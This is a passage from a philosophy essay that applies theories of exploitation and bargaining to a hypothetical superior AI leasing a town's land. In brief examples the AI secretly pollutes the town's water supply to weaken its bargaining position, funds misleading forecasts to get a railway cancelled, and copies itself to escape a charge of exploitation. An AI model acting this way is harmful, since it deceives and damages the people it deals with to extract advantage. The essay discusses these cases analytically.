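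### Why the town gets less than half

If the two sides start with equal money gains and $1 million a year moves from the town to the AI, the AI's utility gain rises by 0.2%, from 500 to 501. The town's falls by only about 0.05%, because an extra million adds little to its utility once it has $510 million. The product of the two utility gains therefore rises. It keeps rising as more money moves to the AI, until the town's money gain is down to $231 million. At that point, moving one more million would change both sides' utility gains by the same percentage. The side whose marginal utility falls faster gets less money, because it loses little utility by giving some up when it has a lot.

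We can also see this by comparing how much risk each side would run to get its way. Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, describes an argument by the economists Frederik Zeuthen and John Harsanyi that the side that would lose relatively less by conceding should concede. Suppose the town demands a gain of $500 million and the AI offers $231 million. The town would accept up to a 19% chance of losing the deal to get the larger sum, while the AI would accept up to a 35% chance to pay the smaller one. The town is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it gives way. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, uses a different model, in which tougher bargaining always raises the risk of breakdown, and also finds that the more risk-averse side gets a smaller share.

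Needing more can sometimes strengthen a bargainer's position. In another of Ferguson's examples, two people must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one of them needs $20 to pay a debt, the other can push her towards accepting little more than $20. But if she needs $80, and $50 is almost as useless to her as nothing, she is in the stronger position. A town that had to spend $600 million a year to relocate its residents might therefore drive a harder bargain than one that only wanted a new school.

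### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) showed that a different set of four axioms also picks out a single solution. Three of them, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, are also Nash's, as Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*. The fourth is monotonicity, which replaces Nash's independence axiom and means roughly that a party should not end up worse off because the options have improved in its favour.

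Under this solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The most the town could gain is the whole $1,000 million, which would raise its utility by ln(101), or about 4.62. The most the AI could gain is 1,000. So

ln(1 + *g*/10)/4.62 = (1,000 − *g*)/1,000.

This gives a *g* of about 275. Each side gets about 73% of its greatest possible utility gain, and the rent is about $285 million.

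The two solutions can differ by much more than $44 million. Suppose a law capped the rent at $300 million, which is more than the rent under either solution. Nash's solution would not change, since the cap would rule out only deals that the parties would not have chosen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the town's gain would fall from $275 million to about $163 million, because the cap lowers the most that the town could get. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether a party's best possible outcome should affect what it gets, and the axioms include an answer to that question without an argument for it.

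Ferguson reports two objections that Wertheimer raised against using bargaining theory as a test of fairness. The first is that bargaining theorists do not agree on a single solution. The second is that, even if they did, a theory of what self-interested bargainers would do might not tell us what is fair. The second objection is harder to answer than the first, which need not defeat the test. Both solutions put the fair rent far above $11 million, so a council could object to the AI's offer without choosing between them.

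### A weak no-deal position

Bargaining solutions take each side's no-deal position as given, however it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled. Given time, she might sell her phone for $1,000, but she needs money at once and would take as little as $100. The only buyer she can find would pay at most $200. If both sides' utility is linear in money, Nash's solution sets the price at $150. Agreeing to that price may be rational for both of them, but she gets so little only because someone robbed her.

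The same thing could happen to the town. Suppose its land was worth $410 million a year to it until a polluter ruined the water supply and reduced that value to $10 million. With linear utilities, the pollution lowers the rent from $710 million to $510 million. The AI gains the $200 million that the town loses, although the AI did nothing wrong. If the AI could cause such damage without being caught, it would have a reason to do so before making an offer.

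Poverty also lowers the rent when it makes the town more cautious. A second town might have an identical site but $90 million more income from elsewhere. With log utility, Nash's solution gives it a gain of about $342 million, which is $111 million more than the poorer town gets.

Nash analyses a case in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent, so his model excludes an AI that could seize the site. He also assumes that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. His solution therefore does not predict what a superior AI would pay. It could still serve as a standard for what the AI should pay, because it shows how the gains would be divided if the town could bargain as well as the AI. This standard would correct for the AI's greater skill, but not for the town's weaker position if there is no deal.

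Ferguson argues that bargaining solutions test whether a deal is rational, not whether it is fair. Suppose two people trade apples for money and then each burns half of what they gained. They have behaved irrationally, since both wanted more apples and more money, but neither has treated the other unfairly. If one of them freely gives part of her gain to the other, the result is unequal but not unfair. For Ferguson, any division is fair as long as no past injustice has weakened one side's bargaining position. Judging a division then requires deciding what counts as an injustice, which depends on who justly owned what before the deal.

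### Meeting basic needs

Some philosophers judge a deal by whether it gives the weaker party enough. Ruth Sample, whose view Ferguson discusses at length, argues that we exploit people when we deal with them for advantage in a way that fails to respect their value as human beings, for example by ignoring what they need to live well.

Snyder develops the idea for employers. Everyone has a general duty to help people in need, but normally has a good deal of choice about whom to help and when. Once an employer profits from a particular worker, Snyder argues, the duty becomes specific. The employer must give up as much of its gain as is reasonable until the worker reaches a decent minimum standard of living. Three limits keep this from demanding too much:

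- The duty depends on how far the worker relies on the job. Someone who pays a neighbour's child to wash a car does not owe the child a pension.
- The employer may keep enough for a flourishing life, though not for luxuries.
- The employer need not go out of business. Snyder imagines Debbie, who makes cheap widgets and would like to pay a living wage, but whose competitors would ruin her if she did. She does not exploit her workers as long as she does what she can, for instance by providing cheap, healthy food.

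A long lease on a town's only source of income could create a similar dependence. Suppose the town needs $40 million a year to give its residents decent housing, schools and medical care. The AI's offer would leave the town $29 million short, while the AI would gain $999 million. A standard like Snyder's would require the AI to pay at least $40 million a year, which it could easily afford. The town would then gain $30 million a year, or 3% of the surplus.

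The needs standard explains why the $11 million offer looks worse when the town is poor. But a deal can meet someone's needs and still be unfair. A buyer can treat a rich man unfairly by paying too little for his yacht, even though the man will not go hungry. Likewise, the town with another $90 million a year could already pay for housing and schools, so under the needs standard it would have no complaint about a rent of $11 million.

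A deal can also be fair without meeting basic needs. Two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and so can a cook who gets the best possible price for her meals but cannot live on it. Sample allows for this by not counting a deal as exploitative if no mutually beneficial deal could meet the weaker party's needs. With that exception, Sample's standard no longer counts the cook's deal as exploitative, but it also doesn't provide her with enough to live on.

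The basic-needs standard is also hard to apply to small purchases. If someone buys an apple from a stall, the price can hardly depend on whether the seller earns enough to live on that day, because her earnings also depend on how many other apples she sells and how long she works. This problem mostly disappears in a lease that provides a town's whole income.

Another objection is moral hazard, meaning that people may take more risks if someone else has to cover their losses. In Ferguson's example, B has $50, and A can either take $50 for certain or gamble on an even chance of $100 or nothing. Afterwards they can work together to earn $11. If they are equally rich, they split it. Otherwise, the richer one employs the poorer for $5 and keeps $6.

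If a rule also requires an employer to make sure the worker ends up with at least $10, then B has to pay A $10 when A gambles and loses, and B keeps only $1.

| A's choice | A's expected total | B's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option, with or without the rule | $55.50 | $55.50 |
| Gamble, without the rule | $55.50 | $55.50 |
| Gamble, with the rule | $58.00 | $53.00 |

The rule makes the gamble worth $2.50 more to A, and B bears the cost. Ferguson argues that if B pays, A has taken unfair advantage of B's duty. If B refuses, Sample's account implies that B has exploited A. Either the account leaves out A's exploitation of B, or it implies that B can avoid exploiting A only by being exploited.

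A natural reply to the moral hazard objection is to limit the duty to people who are not responsible for their own need. The limited duty would still cover most of the people whom superior AI might impoverish. It would exclude a town council that gambled away its savings expecting the AI to have to raise the rent, but it would cover designers who lost their customers to AIs, because they did not choose that risk. Moral hazard is therefore a reason to restrict the needs standard, but only a weak reason to reject it in this setting.

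The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exploiting someone who cannot meet her basic needs is plausibly worse than exploiting a rich person, even if needs do not determine which deals are exploitative. In Wertheimer's terms, unmet needs would add to the moral weight of an unfair deal.

### Comparing human and AI utility

Berkey describes a sweatshop owner whose welfare rises from 100 to 110 when he hires a worker whose welfare rises from 10 to 12. The owner seems to gain five times as much as the worker. That comparison makes sense only if a unit of welfare means the same thing for both. We can make a reasonable guess at how two humans' welfare compares, since they have similar bodies and needs. There may be no such basis for comparing a town with a superior AI, and it is unclear whether an AI would have any welfare at all.

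This rules out some standards but not others. Equal division of the surplus in money compares only dollars, so it still gives a rent of $510 million. The two bargaining solutions also still work. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and the best deal by his method gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Each man's units are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more. If Jack's numbers were ten times larger, his gain would be 50 and the deal would be the same. Nash's method requires an AI to have consistent preferences between outcomes and gambles, but it doesn't require the AI to feel anything.

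The bargaining solutions do depend on those preferences. If the AI also had log utility and a no-deal income of $10 million, the two sides would be in identical positions and the town would gain $500 million instead of $231 million. A developer who could make an AI more willing to take risks could therefore lower the rent that Nash's solution prescribes, without changing the site or the town.

A third kind of bargaining solution gives both sides equal gains in utility. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, develop a family of these "egalitarian" solutions, which require utilities that can be compared between people. To apply them to the town and the AI, someone would have to decide how much money for the AI counts as much as a doubling of the town's income, and the town's gain would depend almost entirely on that decision.

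| Money for the AI that counts as much as doubling the town's income | Town's gain if utility gains are equal |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $993 million |
| $100 million | $448 million |
| $1,000 million | $10 million |

The last row is especially odd because an equal split of utility gives 99% of the surplus to an AI that barely benefits from money. The AI gains so little from each dollar that it needs far more dollars than the town to gain as much. Anyone who wanted money to go where it did the most good would give more of it to the town.

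The needs standard requires less information about the AI. The town needs $40 million for housing, schools and medicine, and that figure can be calculated without measuring the AI's welfare. But Snyder also limits how much the stronger party must give up, and that limit does depend on the AI's welfare. An employer may keep enough for a flourishing life but not for luxuries such as gold-plated sinks. An AI has no obvious equivalent of either. If it has no welfare, it has no flourishing to protect, so the limit would never excuse it from paying. If it does have welfare, someone would have to decide whether another data centre was a necessity or a luxury.

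## Market prices and just ownership as tests of fair terms

Equal division, bargaining solutions and basic needs base the fair price on facts about the two parties, such as what each would accept or what one of them needs to live on. A much older idea is that the fair price is the one the market charges everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas seems to have held this view, as did the English philosopher John Locke. Locke thought that a merchant who shipped corn to Dunkirk during a near-famine could fairly charge the high market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

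Actual market prices can be unfair, for instance when a single company controls the supply. Some philosophers therefore judge terms against those of an imaginary market. Others consider how the parties came to own what they trade.

### Wertheimer's competitive price

Wertheimer proposed that the fair price is the competitive market price, the one that would form among many informed buyers and sellers, none able to set terms alone. Richard (2021), in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, illustrates this with one of Wertheimer's cases. Joe's car is stuck in a snowstorm. Jane would tow it for as little as 50 denarii, and Joe would pay up to 100. As the only rescuer, Jane can ask for 100. If Ann arrives and is also willing to tow it for 50, the price drops to 50 unless they collude. On Wertheimer's test, 50 is the fair price whether or not Ann arrives, and Jane exploits Joe if she charges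 more.

The test works well in the case of the desert hiker, which was a problem for equal division. Competing sellers would charge her a few dollars for water, so a stranger who asks for $1,000 takes unfair advantage of her, however much she gains. Because the test compares prices instead of welfare, it works equally well whether or not an AI has welfare.

The requirement that both sides be informed is harder to apply to a superior AI, which would know far more than the people it dealt with. Some advantages in knowledge are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that universities sell information that their students lack. Suppose the AI spends $20 million surveying farmland, finds a rare mineral under one field, and buys the field at the ordinary price. A fully informed owner would have demanded much more. But if the AI always had to pay the fully informed price, it would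 never recover the cost of a survey, and nobody would find the mineral.

### The town's site in a competitive market

The AI that offers the town $11 million a year has no competitors, so to find the competitive rent we have to imagine other bidders. Suppose ten towns own equivalent sites, each worth $10 million a year to its town. Every AI needs one site and would get $1,010 million a year from it.

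| AIs bidding | Sites | Competitive rent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | $10 million |
| 10 | 10 | Anything from $10 million to $1,010 million |
| 11 | 10 | $1,010 million |

With eleven AIs, one has no site and will outbid the others until the rent reaches $1,010 million. With nine, one town has no tenant and will undercut the others until the rent falls to $10 million. By Wertheimer's test, the offer of $11 million is therefore $999 million too low if there are eleven AIs and $1 million too high if there are nine. If some AIs valued the sites more than others did, the rent would change more gradually with the number of AIs, but it could still end up near either limit. A deal that gives the town 0.1% of the surplus can therefore pass the test easily.

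It is difficult to decide which of these markets to imagine, as *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor* (Kuyumcuoğlu 2023) shows with the example of a collector who needs one last piece of porcelain. The shopkeeper learns of this and raises the price. This looks like overcharging, but the piece is valuable because it is rare, and the collector might not want it in a market with many such pieces. Similarly, if the town's site is the only one of its kind, imagining many sellers removes what makes it valuable.

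Kuyumcuoğlu also considers a single worldwide market for garment workers. If densely populated places had lower wages in such a market, the competitive wage might be lower in Manhattan than in Brahmanbaria, Bangladesh. Garment workers in Manhattan would then be exploiting their employers.

A reasonable rule is to keep the real number of sites and the real uses for them, and to imagine that everyone with a use for a site bids independently. Landowners might do well under this rule, because AIs can copy themselves and so the number of bidders could grow much faster than the number of sites. But a thousand copies that bid together act as a single buyer. Someone applying the test would have to decide whether to count them as a thousand competitors, which would bring the fair rent close to $1,010 million, or as one customer who wants a lot of land.

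### A wage that nobody could live on

For workers, copying has the opposite effect, because their wages cannot stay above the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Suppose this cost is $2 an hour, and a worker needs $8 an hour to live on. On Wertheimer's test, an employer who pays her $1 an hour exploits her, because she would get $2 in a competitive market, but an employer who pays her $2 does not, even though she needs $6 more to live on.

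The economists Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson had already defined exploitation in a way that gives a similar result. They held that employers exploit workers when they pay them less than their marginal product, which is what one more worker adds to the firm's revenue. Under perfect competition nobody earns less than that, so by this definition exploitation is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that moral argument, not a definition, should settle whether competitive markets can exploit people.

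Ruth Sample similarly argues that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as fair. Her example, as Kuyumcuoğlu reports, is Pacific Rim countries, where the labour market is competitive but wages are low because there are many more workers than capitalists. AI would make the imbalance far larger, since a company could add workers by copying them. Snyder objects that a wage can match the hypothetical market price and still not cover a worker's basic needs.

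Kuyumcuoğlu has other doubts about the test but thinks Wertheimer can answer Snyder. A famine, a corrupt government or a history of colonial rule may be terrible and may explain why the market wage is so low, but it doesn't show that an employer who pays that wage is exploiting anyone. Wertheimer wrote only that the competitive price may be non-exploitative, and left open whether it was just.

The best defence of the test is this limited purpose. An employer who paid $8 an hour for work a machine could do for $2 would be giving away $6 an hour, and it is not obvious why that employer should cover the gap instead of everyone who profits from AI. A tax on AI income could make them all contribute without changing any wage. But the limited purpose also makes passing the test less reassuring, because every deal in an economy could pass while most people earned too little to live on.

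### Whether competition makes a price fair

Richard identifies a stronger claim in the debate, that competition makes it unnecessary to choose a theory of fairness. If an employer could afford a wage that was fairer by anyone's standard, a rival would already be offering it to attract the workers. In a competitive market, nobody can raise the wage without harming someone else, such as the workers who would lose their jobs.

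Richard tests this claim by comparing two factories that make widgets. Corporate Factory hires workers in a competitive labour market and tells them what to do. At Competition Factory, the workers are self-employed. Each worker rents a place on the assembly line for the day, buys half-finished widgets from the worker before her, adds some screws, and sells the widgets to the worker after her. Everyone competes over every step, so no one can take advantage of anyone. But the haggling wastes so much time that the factory makes far fewer widgets.

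If more competition makes a price fairer, Competition Factory is the fairer of the two, although everyone there is poorer. Corporate Factory could pay its workers what they would have earned at Competition Factory and still have money left over, because it avoids the haggling. Competition cannot determine who should get that money, because the money exists only where competition stops, so some other principle must divide that part of the surplus. Software agents might one day make haggling almost free, which would weaken the example.

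A defender could reply that a price is fair enough if it results from a competitive process, even if more competition was possible. Richard answers with the example of a remote village where one company mines a valuable metal and pays barely enough to live on. Rivals stay away because setting up there costs too much. On this view the wage is fair because nobody has interfered with competition, and it would be unfair only if the company had kept rivals out with armed guards or friends in government. Richard argues that this distinction relies on a libertarian theory of property, so the test is no longer neutral between theories of fairness.

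The town is in the same position as the village. If the AI is the only bidder because nobody else has managed to build one like it, the process view allows a rent of $11 million. Wertheimer's hypothetical price rules it out if rival bidders would have pushed the rent higher, but then someone has to decide which rivals to imagine.

The source of the pressure on the weaker party raises a similar problem. A woman who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, which is not unfair. The higher price is more troubling if someone stole her lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the fair price may be the price in a just market. Identifying that price would require a theory of who ought to own what.

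### Steiner on earlier injustice

According to the philosopher Hillel Steiner, one party to a deal exploits the other if it gains more, and the other gains less, than each would have without an earlier injustice. According to *Hillel Steiner*, a project outline published by Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, a price can also be unjust because someone curtailed the freedom of a third party, rather than that of the person who gets the bad price.

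Suppose a second AI would pay $600 million a year for the town's site, but officials have unjustly barred it from bidding. The first AI rents the site for $11 million a year, when without the ban it would have had to pay slightly more than $600 million. On Steiner's account, the first AI exploits the town even if it had nothing to do with the ban, but the same rent would not be exploitative if the second AI had never existed.

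The town's complaint could therefore depend on the rights of AIs. Laws that stop AIs from owning property may also stop them from bidding for it. The town then loses a buyer, which is an injustice to the town if AIs have a right to trade, but not otherwise. A firm that owned the second AI could bid in its place, so the problem would arise mainly for AIs without owners.

Steiner's account gives no more protection than Wertheimer's to a worker whose skills have lost their value. On his view, her employer exploits her if she earns $2 an hour because an earlier injustice removed her other options. But if nobody acted unjustly and her wage is low because machines are cheap, $2 an hour is not exploitation, even if she has very little and her employer could afford to pay much more.

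### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer looks at ownership across a whole society. Marx held that capitalists exploit workers by taking some of what their labour produces. In *Property relations vs. surplus value in Marxian exploitation*, Roemer (1994) points out that this definition leaves out ownership, although Marxists expected the end of private ownership to end exploitation. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, he instead treats exploitation as the result of an unjust inequality in productive assets.

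In one of Roemer's examples, Andrea owns a big machine and Bob a small one. Bob could make a living with his own machine, but Andrea offers him a job on hers that gives him the same living for less work, and her profits support her too. Bob gains, and nobody forces him to accept. Roemer thinks Andrea exploits him, but only if she has no just claim to so much more machinery.

Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, divides society into a group and everyone else. The others exploit the group if three conditions hold:

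1. The group would be better off if it withdrew from society with an equal share per head of the alienable productive assets, meaning things like land and machines that can change hands.
2. The others would be worse off if they withdrew with their equal share per head.
3. The others would be worse off if the group withdrew with only what it owns now.

Suppose humans receive 20 in trade with AIs. They would have 15 if they left with what they own, and 200 if they left with an equal share of all assets. The table adds figures for the AIs, which own themselves in this example.

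| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Trade under present ownership | 20 | 3,900 |
| Separate, each side keeping what it owns | 15 | 3,850 |
| Separate, each side taking an equal share of assets | 200 | 2,000 |

All three conditions hold. With equal shares, humans would have 200 instead of 20 and the AIs would have 2,000 instead of 3,900. If humans left with their own property, the AIs would lose 50. On Roemer's test the AIs therefore exploit humans, even though humans gain 5 from the trade and even if every price is competitive. Feudal serfs had a different complaint because, unlike the humans in this example, they would have been better off leaving with just their own land and labour.

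Humans and AIs would not have to separate to correct unjust ownership. If humans owned half the assets, they could produce 200 with them or lease them to AIs that could produce 2,000. Any rent between those amounts would benefit both sides, and humans would start from a much stronger bargaining position.

The result also depends on whether AIs are assets. If a firm owns them, they are part of the property to share out. If they own themselves, their abilities are more like human talents, which Roemer's capitalist test leaves with whoever has them. Roemer also describes a "socialist" test, in which people withdraw with a share of everyone's talents as well as a share of the property. If humans could take half of the AIs' abilities along with half of the other assets, they might produce 2,000 instead of 200.

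Roemer's conditions can hold where nothing looks like exploitation. The philosopher Jon Elster imagines a puritan group that works hard only because it enjoys looking down on its lazy neighbours. If the neighbours left with an equal share of the assets, they would do better and the puritans would lose their motivation, but the two groups never trade. Veneziani (2008) argues in *Exploitation, inequality, and power* that a definition of exploitation must also refer to power.

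Veneziani's other concern is that Roemer's models do not let people save. If people can save, capital may accumulate until labour becomes scarce, and profits and exploitation fall to zero. Superior AI could prevent this, because if machines can do all the work, accumulating more of them will not make human labour scarce.

### Counting copies

The size of an equal share per head depends on how many humans and AIs there are. The figures above assume 8 billion of each. Suppose that income is proportional to assets, so that humans could make 400 with all the assets and AIs could make 4,000. Suppose also that copying an AI does not change total output.

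| Number of AIs | Humans' equal share of assets | What humans would have | Result on Roemer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs do not count as heads | 100% | 400 | AIs exploit humans |
| 8 billion | 50% | 200 | AIs exploit humans |
| 72 billion | 10% | 40 | AIs exploit humans |
| 152 billion | 5% | 20 | No exploitation |
| 792 billion | 1% | 4 | Humans exploit AIs |

With 152 billion AIs, humans would get 20 from an equal share, the same as they get now. With 792 billion, the AIs would get 3,960 from an equal share, more than the 3,900 they get now. Humans would lose by taking an equal share, and would also lose if the AIs left with what they own. All three conditions then hold with the roles of humans and AIs reversed, even though the trade is the same and humans own no more than before.

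An AI could thus clear itself of the charge of exploitation by copying itself. One remedy is to count an AI and all its copies as one individual, and another is to count only the AIs that existed on a certain date. Both seem arbitrary if each copy has a life and interests of its own. Human populations also grow through people's choices, and few would deny a child an equal share because her parents chose to have her. But people cannot have 800 billion children to strengthen their claim to property. If AIs have no interests, there is no reason to count them, and the problem disappears.

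Roemer also considers dividing assets in proportion to the labour each person performs. That would be worse for humans, because with the same figures they would have a complaint only if they did more than 5% of all the work.

### Claims based on human work and data

AIs learned much of what they know from text, pictures and code that people made. This might give people a claim on what AIs earn that does not depend on population numbers.

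One version of the claim comes from an argument about labour. The nineteenth-century writer Thomas Hodgskin held that people have a natural right to what they produce, and that capitalists profit from an artificial right created by law. The philosopher G. A. Cohen later argued that workers can have a complaint even if they don't create value, as long as they create the product that has value. People who made the training material can argue something similar, because the AI would not exist without it. But engineers, chip makers and investors contributed too, and AIs may do most of the work of building later AIs. The argument supports a claim to a share but doesn't show how large that share should be.

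Standard ways of measuring a contribution produce very different results. Suppose an AI learned from the work of a billion people. Removing one person's work would leave the AI almost exactly the same, so that person's marginal product is close to zero, but the AI would not exist if all the work were removed. If the AI earned $1 trillion a year and a fifth of that, $200 billion, was due to the training material, an equal division would give each contributor $200 a year. Under payment by marginal product, each would receive almost nothing, and the payments would total far less than $200 billion.

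Wertheimer's test leads to the smaller figure, because in a competitive market for training material, a billion people with similar things to sell would undercut each other. Steiner's account may not help much either. Even if developers unjustly took the material without permission, we would need to know what people would have charged for it. They might have settled for a few cents each if they had bargained individually, but they might have got a large part of the surplus if they had bargained together and could have withheld everything.

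A case in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* (Wenner and Gray, 2026) suggests a different approach. A steals something B needs, then offers to sell some of it back at the competitive market price. B is better off buying than not buying, and the price would normally be fair. But A still owes B for the theft, so B should get better terms. If training an AI on a designer's work violated her rights, she could argue that she too should get better terms when the AI offers to sell designs to her at the market price.

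The comparison is imperfect because the designer still has her work, though she has lost a licence fee and perhaps her customers. Human designers also learn from each other without owing each other a share of their income. Unlike them, an AI might replace the whole profession it learned from, but we don't usually think that a better competitor owes compensation to the people it outcompetes. The claim is therefore strongest where developers violated a right that people already had, and weaker when it extends to everything that AIs will ever earn.

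### Traders who shape their own bargaining position

Wenner and Gray are mainly concerned with strong parties that keep the other side weak. They call this stage setting: using or committing injustice to rig the conditions for deals. Large companies help write the rules under which they hire and sell, whereas a tow-truck driver does not cause the snowstorm that strands a customer.

When China was drafting a labour contract law, American business groups warned that it would be prohibitively expensive and would damage foreign investment. The final draft gave workers less protection. The drug industry promoted TRIPS, a trade agreement that requires strong patents on medicines. Many essential medicines became more expensive as a result, and access to healthcare is one of the main reasons people in poorer countries join drug trials. Wenner and Gray infer that drug companies can now recruit participants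 for less. This is plausible, though they do not measure how much less participants receive.

A superior AI could do the same to the town. Suppose a planned railway would raise the land's yearly value to the town from $10 million to $60 million. The AI spends part of its profits on misleading forecasts that persuade the state to cancel the railway, and then offers the town $11 million a year to lease the land. The town is $1 million a year better off than with no deal, but $49 million a year worse off than if it had kept the land and got the railway. The AI can use its profits from the lease to pay for the next campaign.

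Wenner and Gray criticise philosophers who treat background injustice as fixed while they judge one deal at a time. They argue that this makes the background look like bad luck and so helps to preserve it. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher they criticise, says his defence of sweatshops is about what to do while poverty and inequality continue. The town's council faces that kind of decision, and it should probably take the $1 million. But a legislature deciding whether AIs may lobby should not treat the cancelled railway as unavoidable. Wenner and Gray do not offer their own theory of exploitation, so their argument shows that the no-deal baseline can mislead but can't be used to work out a fair rent.

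Other writers want to move the whole theory in this direction. *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation* argues that theories about single deals have commitments that prevent them from taking exploitation seriously as a wrong, at least in employment. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) objects to definitions of exploitation that leave out social context. McKeown's *Global Structural Exploitation* argues that liberal theories are not structural enough and that Marxist ones pay too little attention to how class, race and gender interact.

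Gabriel Wollner's version applies most directly to competing AIs. In Wollner's view, a structure exploits people when it puts someone in a position where maximising revenue requires taking unfair advantage of others. An AI that paid towns more than it had to might fall behind rivals that did not. In that case, replacing one greedy AI with a kinder one would achieve little, and a minimum rent for all of them might achieve more.

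### Whether the source of weakness matters

Several philosophers deny that exploitation requires a prior injustice. Robert Goodin argues that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable whatever made them vulnerable. Zwolinski (*Structural Exploitation*, 2011) gives the example of someone stranded in the desert through her own poor planning. A rescuer who demands everything she owns exploits her, even though nobody had treated her unjustly before. Zwolinski also describes a contractor who profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone, by charging the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down.

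Defenders of the historical view can answer that leaving someone to die is unjust, so a rescuer who threatens to do so coerces her. This answer is weaker if she caused the danger herself. Defenders could accept that the rescuer does not exploit her in that case, but it is hard to believe that carelessness entitles him to everything she has. A more moderate view is that he may charge a careless person more, within limits. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti allows for this view by separating whether someone is responsible for a choice from what consequences she should bear for it.

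Suppose a drought rather than a polluter had reduced the value of the town's land from $410 million to $10 million a year. On Steiner's account, a rent of $11 million could be exploitative after the pollution but not after the drought. Yet the town is equally poor in both cases, and the AI makes the same offer and the same profit. The history matters more for deciding who else should pay, since the polluter owes the town compensation but nobody caused the drought.

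Goodin's duty would cover both cases, but it does not determine how much rent would be enough. The town would still need a standard for that, such as the competitive price or its residents' basic needs. The duty also applies only to someone who can have duties, and it is not obvious that a superior AI can.

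## Power, blame and whether a superior AI owes humans fairness

Theories of exploitation based on equal shares, market prices or just ownership locate the wrong in the terms of a deal or the history behind it. In *How exploiters dominate*, the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis (2019) instead locates it in the relationship between the two sides. He defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, in which the powerful turn the vulnerable into their servants and profit from it. On this view, someone can be exploited through a fair deal. That matters for superior AI, which might have enormous power over people and still offer them good terms.

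### The pit

Vrousalis's *Exploitation: A primer* (2018) gives the standard example. A finds B in a pit and could easily pull B out with a rope, but offers to do so only if B pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. B signs the contract. Most people would say that A exploits B, without asking how B fell in or whether A acquired the rope justly. Vrousalis infers that exploitation can arise from any inequality, including a fair one, so unfairness cannot be essential to it.

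In the 2019 version there are two rescuers. One offers B $1 a day for life and the other offers $2. B takes the $2, and Vrousalis thinks B is still exploited, although the rescuers competed for B's labour.

Vrousalis holds that A dominates B when A gets B to treat A's power as her reason for acting, and that this is exploitation if the act also enriches A. A highwayman exploits his victim in this sense, since she hands over her purse only because he has a gun. Power alone is not enough. A doctor has power over a patient, but when things go well the patient takes the medicine for the sake of her health, which she had reason to care about anyway.

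For economic relationships, Vrousalis adds the condition that A must receive more labour from B than A gives in return. This unequal exchange is servitude only when domination produces it, since generous people also give more than they get.

B does not have to be in need to be exploited, either. In another of Vrousalis's cases, one billionaire knows an embarrassing secret about a second and is free to reveal it. In return for silence, he makes the second billionaire mow his lawn for a year. Vrousalis thinks the second billionaire is exploited, even though he has everything he needs.

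### Arneson's surgeon

The philosopher Richard Arneson replies that profiting from someone's vulnerability is wrong only if the terms are unfair. Like Wertheimer and Zwolinski, he uses the example of a surgeon. In the version Vrousalis quotes, the only surgeon in a remote region charges a dying cancer patient a modest price that is better than fair.

Vrousalis agrees that the surgeon need not be an exploiter, because she may not be treating her patients as servants. It is hard to see how this distinguishes her from the rescuer. The patient and B each have their own reasons to want help, but the patient pays because the surgeon won't operate for nothing, and B signs because A won't help her out of the pit for nothing. In both cases, the reason for agreeing depends on the other side's power. The obvious difference is in the terms, specifically how much the powerful side asks for.

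Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, argues that fairness matters by changing only the price. In "Fair Rescuer", A finds B in the same pit and charges a fair price to get B out. If fairness were irrelevant, this would be as exploitative as the original case, but it doesn't seem exploitative. The primer's partial answer is that a seller who charges a fair price still exploits the buyer if the price leaves her at the seller's mercy, for example because she cannot afford it. That is plausible for a patient who goes into lifelong debt to her surgeon, but it shows only that a fair price may not be enough to prevent exploitation, not that fairness is irrelevant.

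Vrousalis has a better case, adapted from one of Arneson's. In Arneson's version, Ant works all summer while Grasshopper lazes about, and in winter Ant sells Grasshopper food at a very high price. Arneson sees nothing wrong with this, because Ant still ends up with less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper. In Vrousalis's version, the careless Grasshopper is at the bottom of a pit, and Ant has three choices.

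| Ant's choice | Ant's welfare | Grasshopper's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Offer work at $1 a day for life | 11 | 1 |
| Offer shelter, which costs Ant nothing | 10 | 2 |

If Ant decides to help, the job offer seems worse than the shelter. Yet with these figures the job gives each side a gain of 1, so it would pass a test of equal gains, and total welfare is 12 either way. The objection to the job offer therefore can't be that Ant gains more or that total welfare is lower.

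This is a strong objection to a theory that says any terms are fair to someone who was careless. It is a weaker objection to a view like Olsaretti's, which allows that the job offer could be unfair even if Grasshopper is responsible for being in the pit.

### A powerful AI that pays well

Suppose the AI offers the town $600 million a year for its site instead of $11 million. That is more than the town would get from an equal split of the surplus or from either bargaining solution. The AI is still the only bidder, and it could badly damage the town. On Arneson's view, the offer exploits nobody if $600 million is a fair rent, however powerful the AI is.

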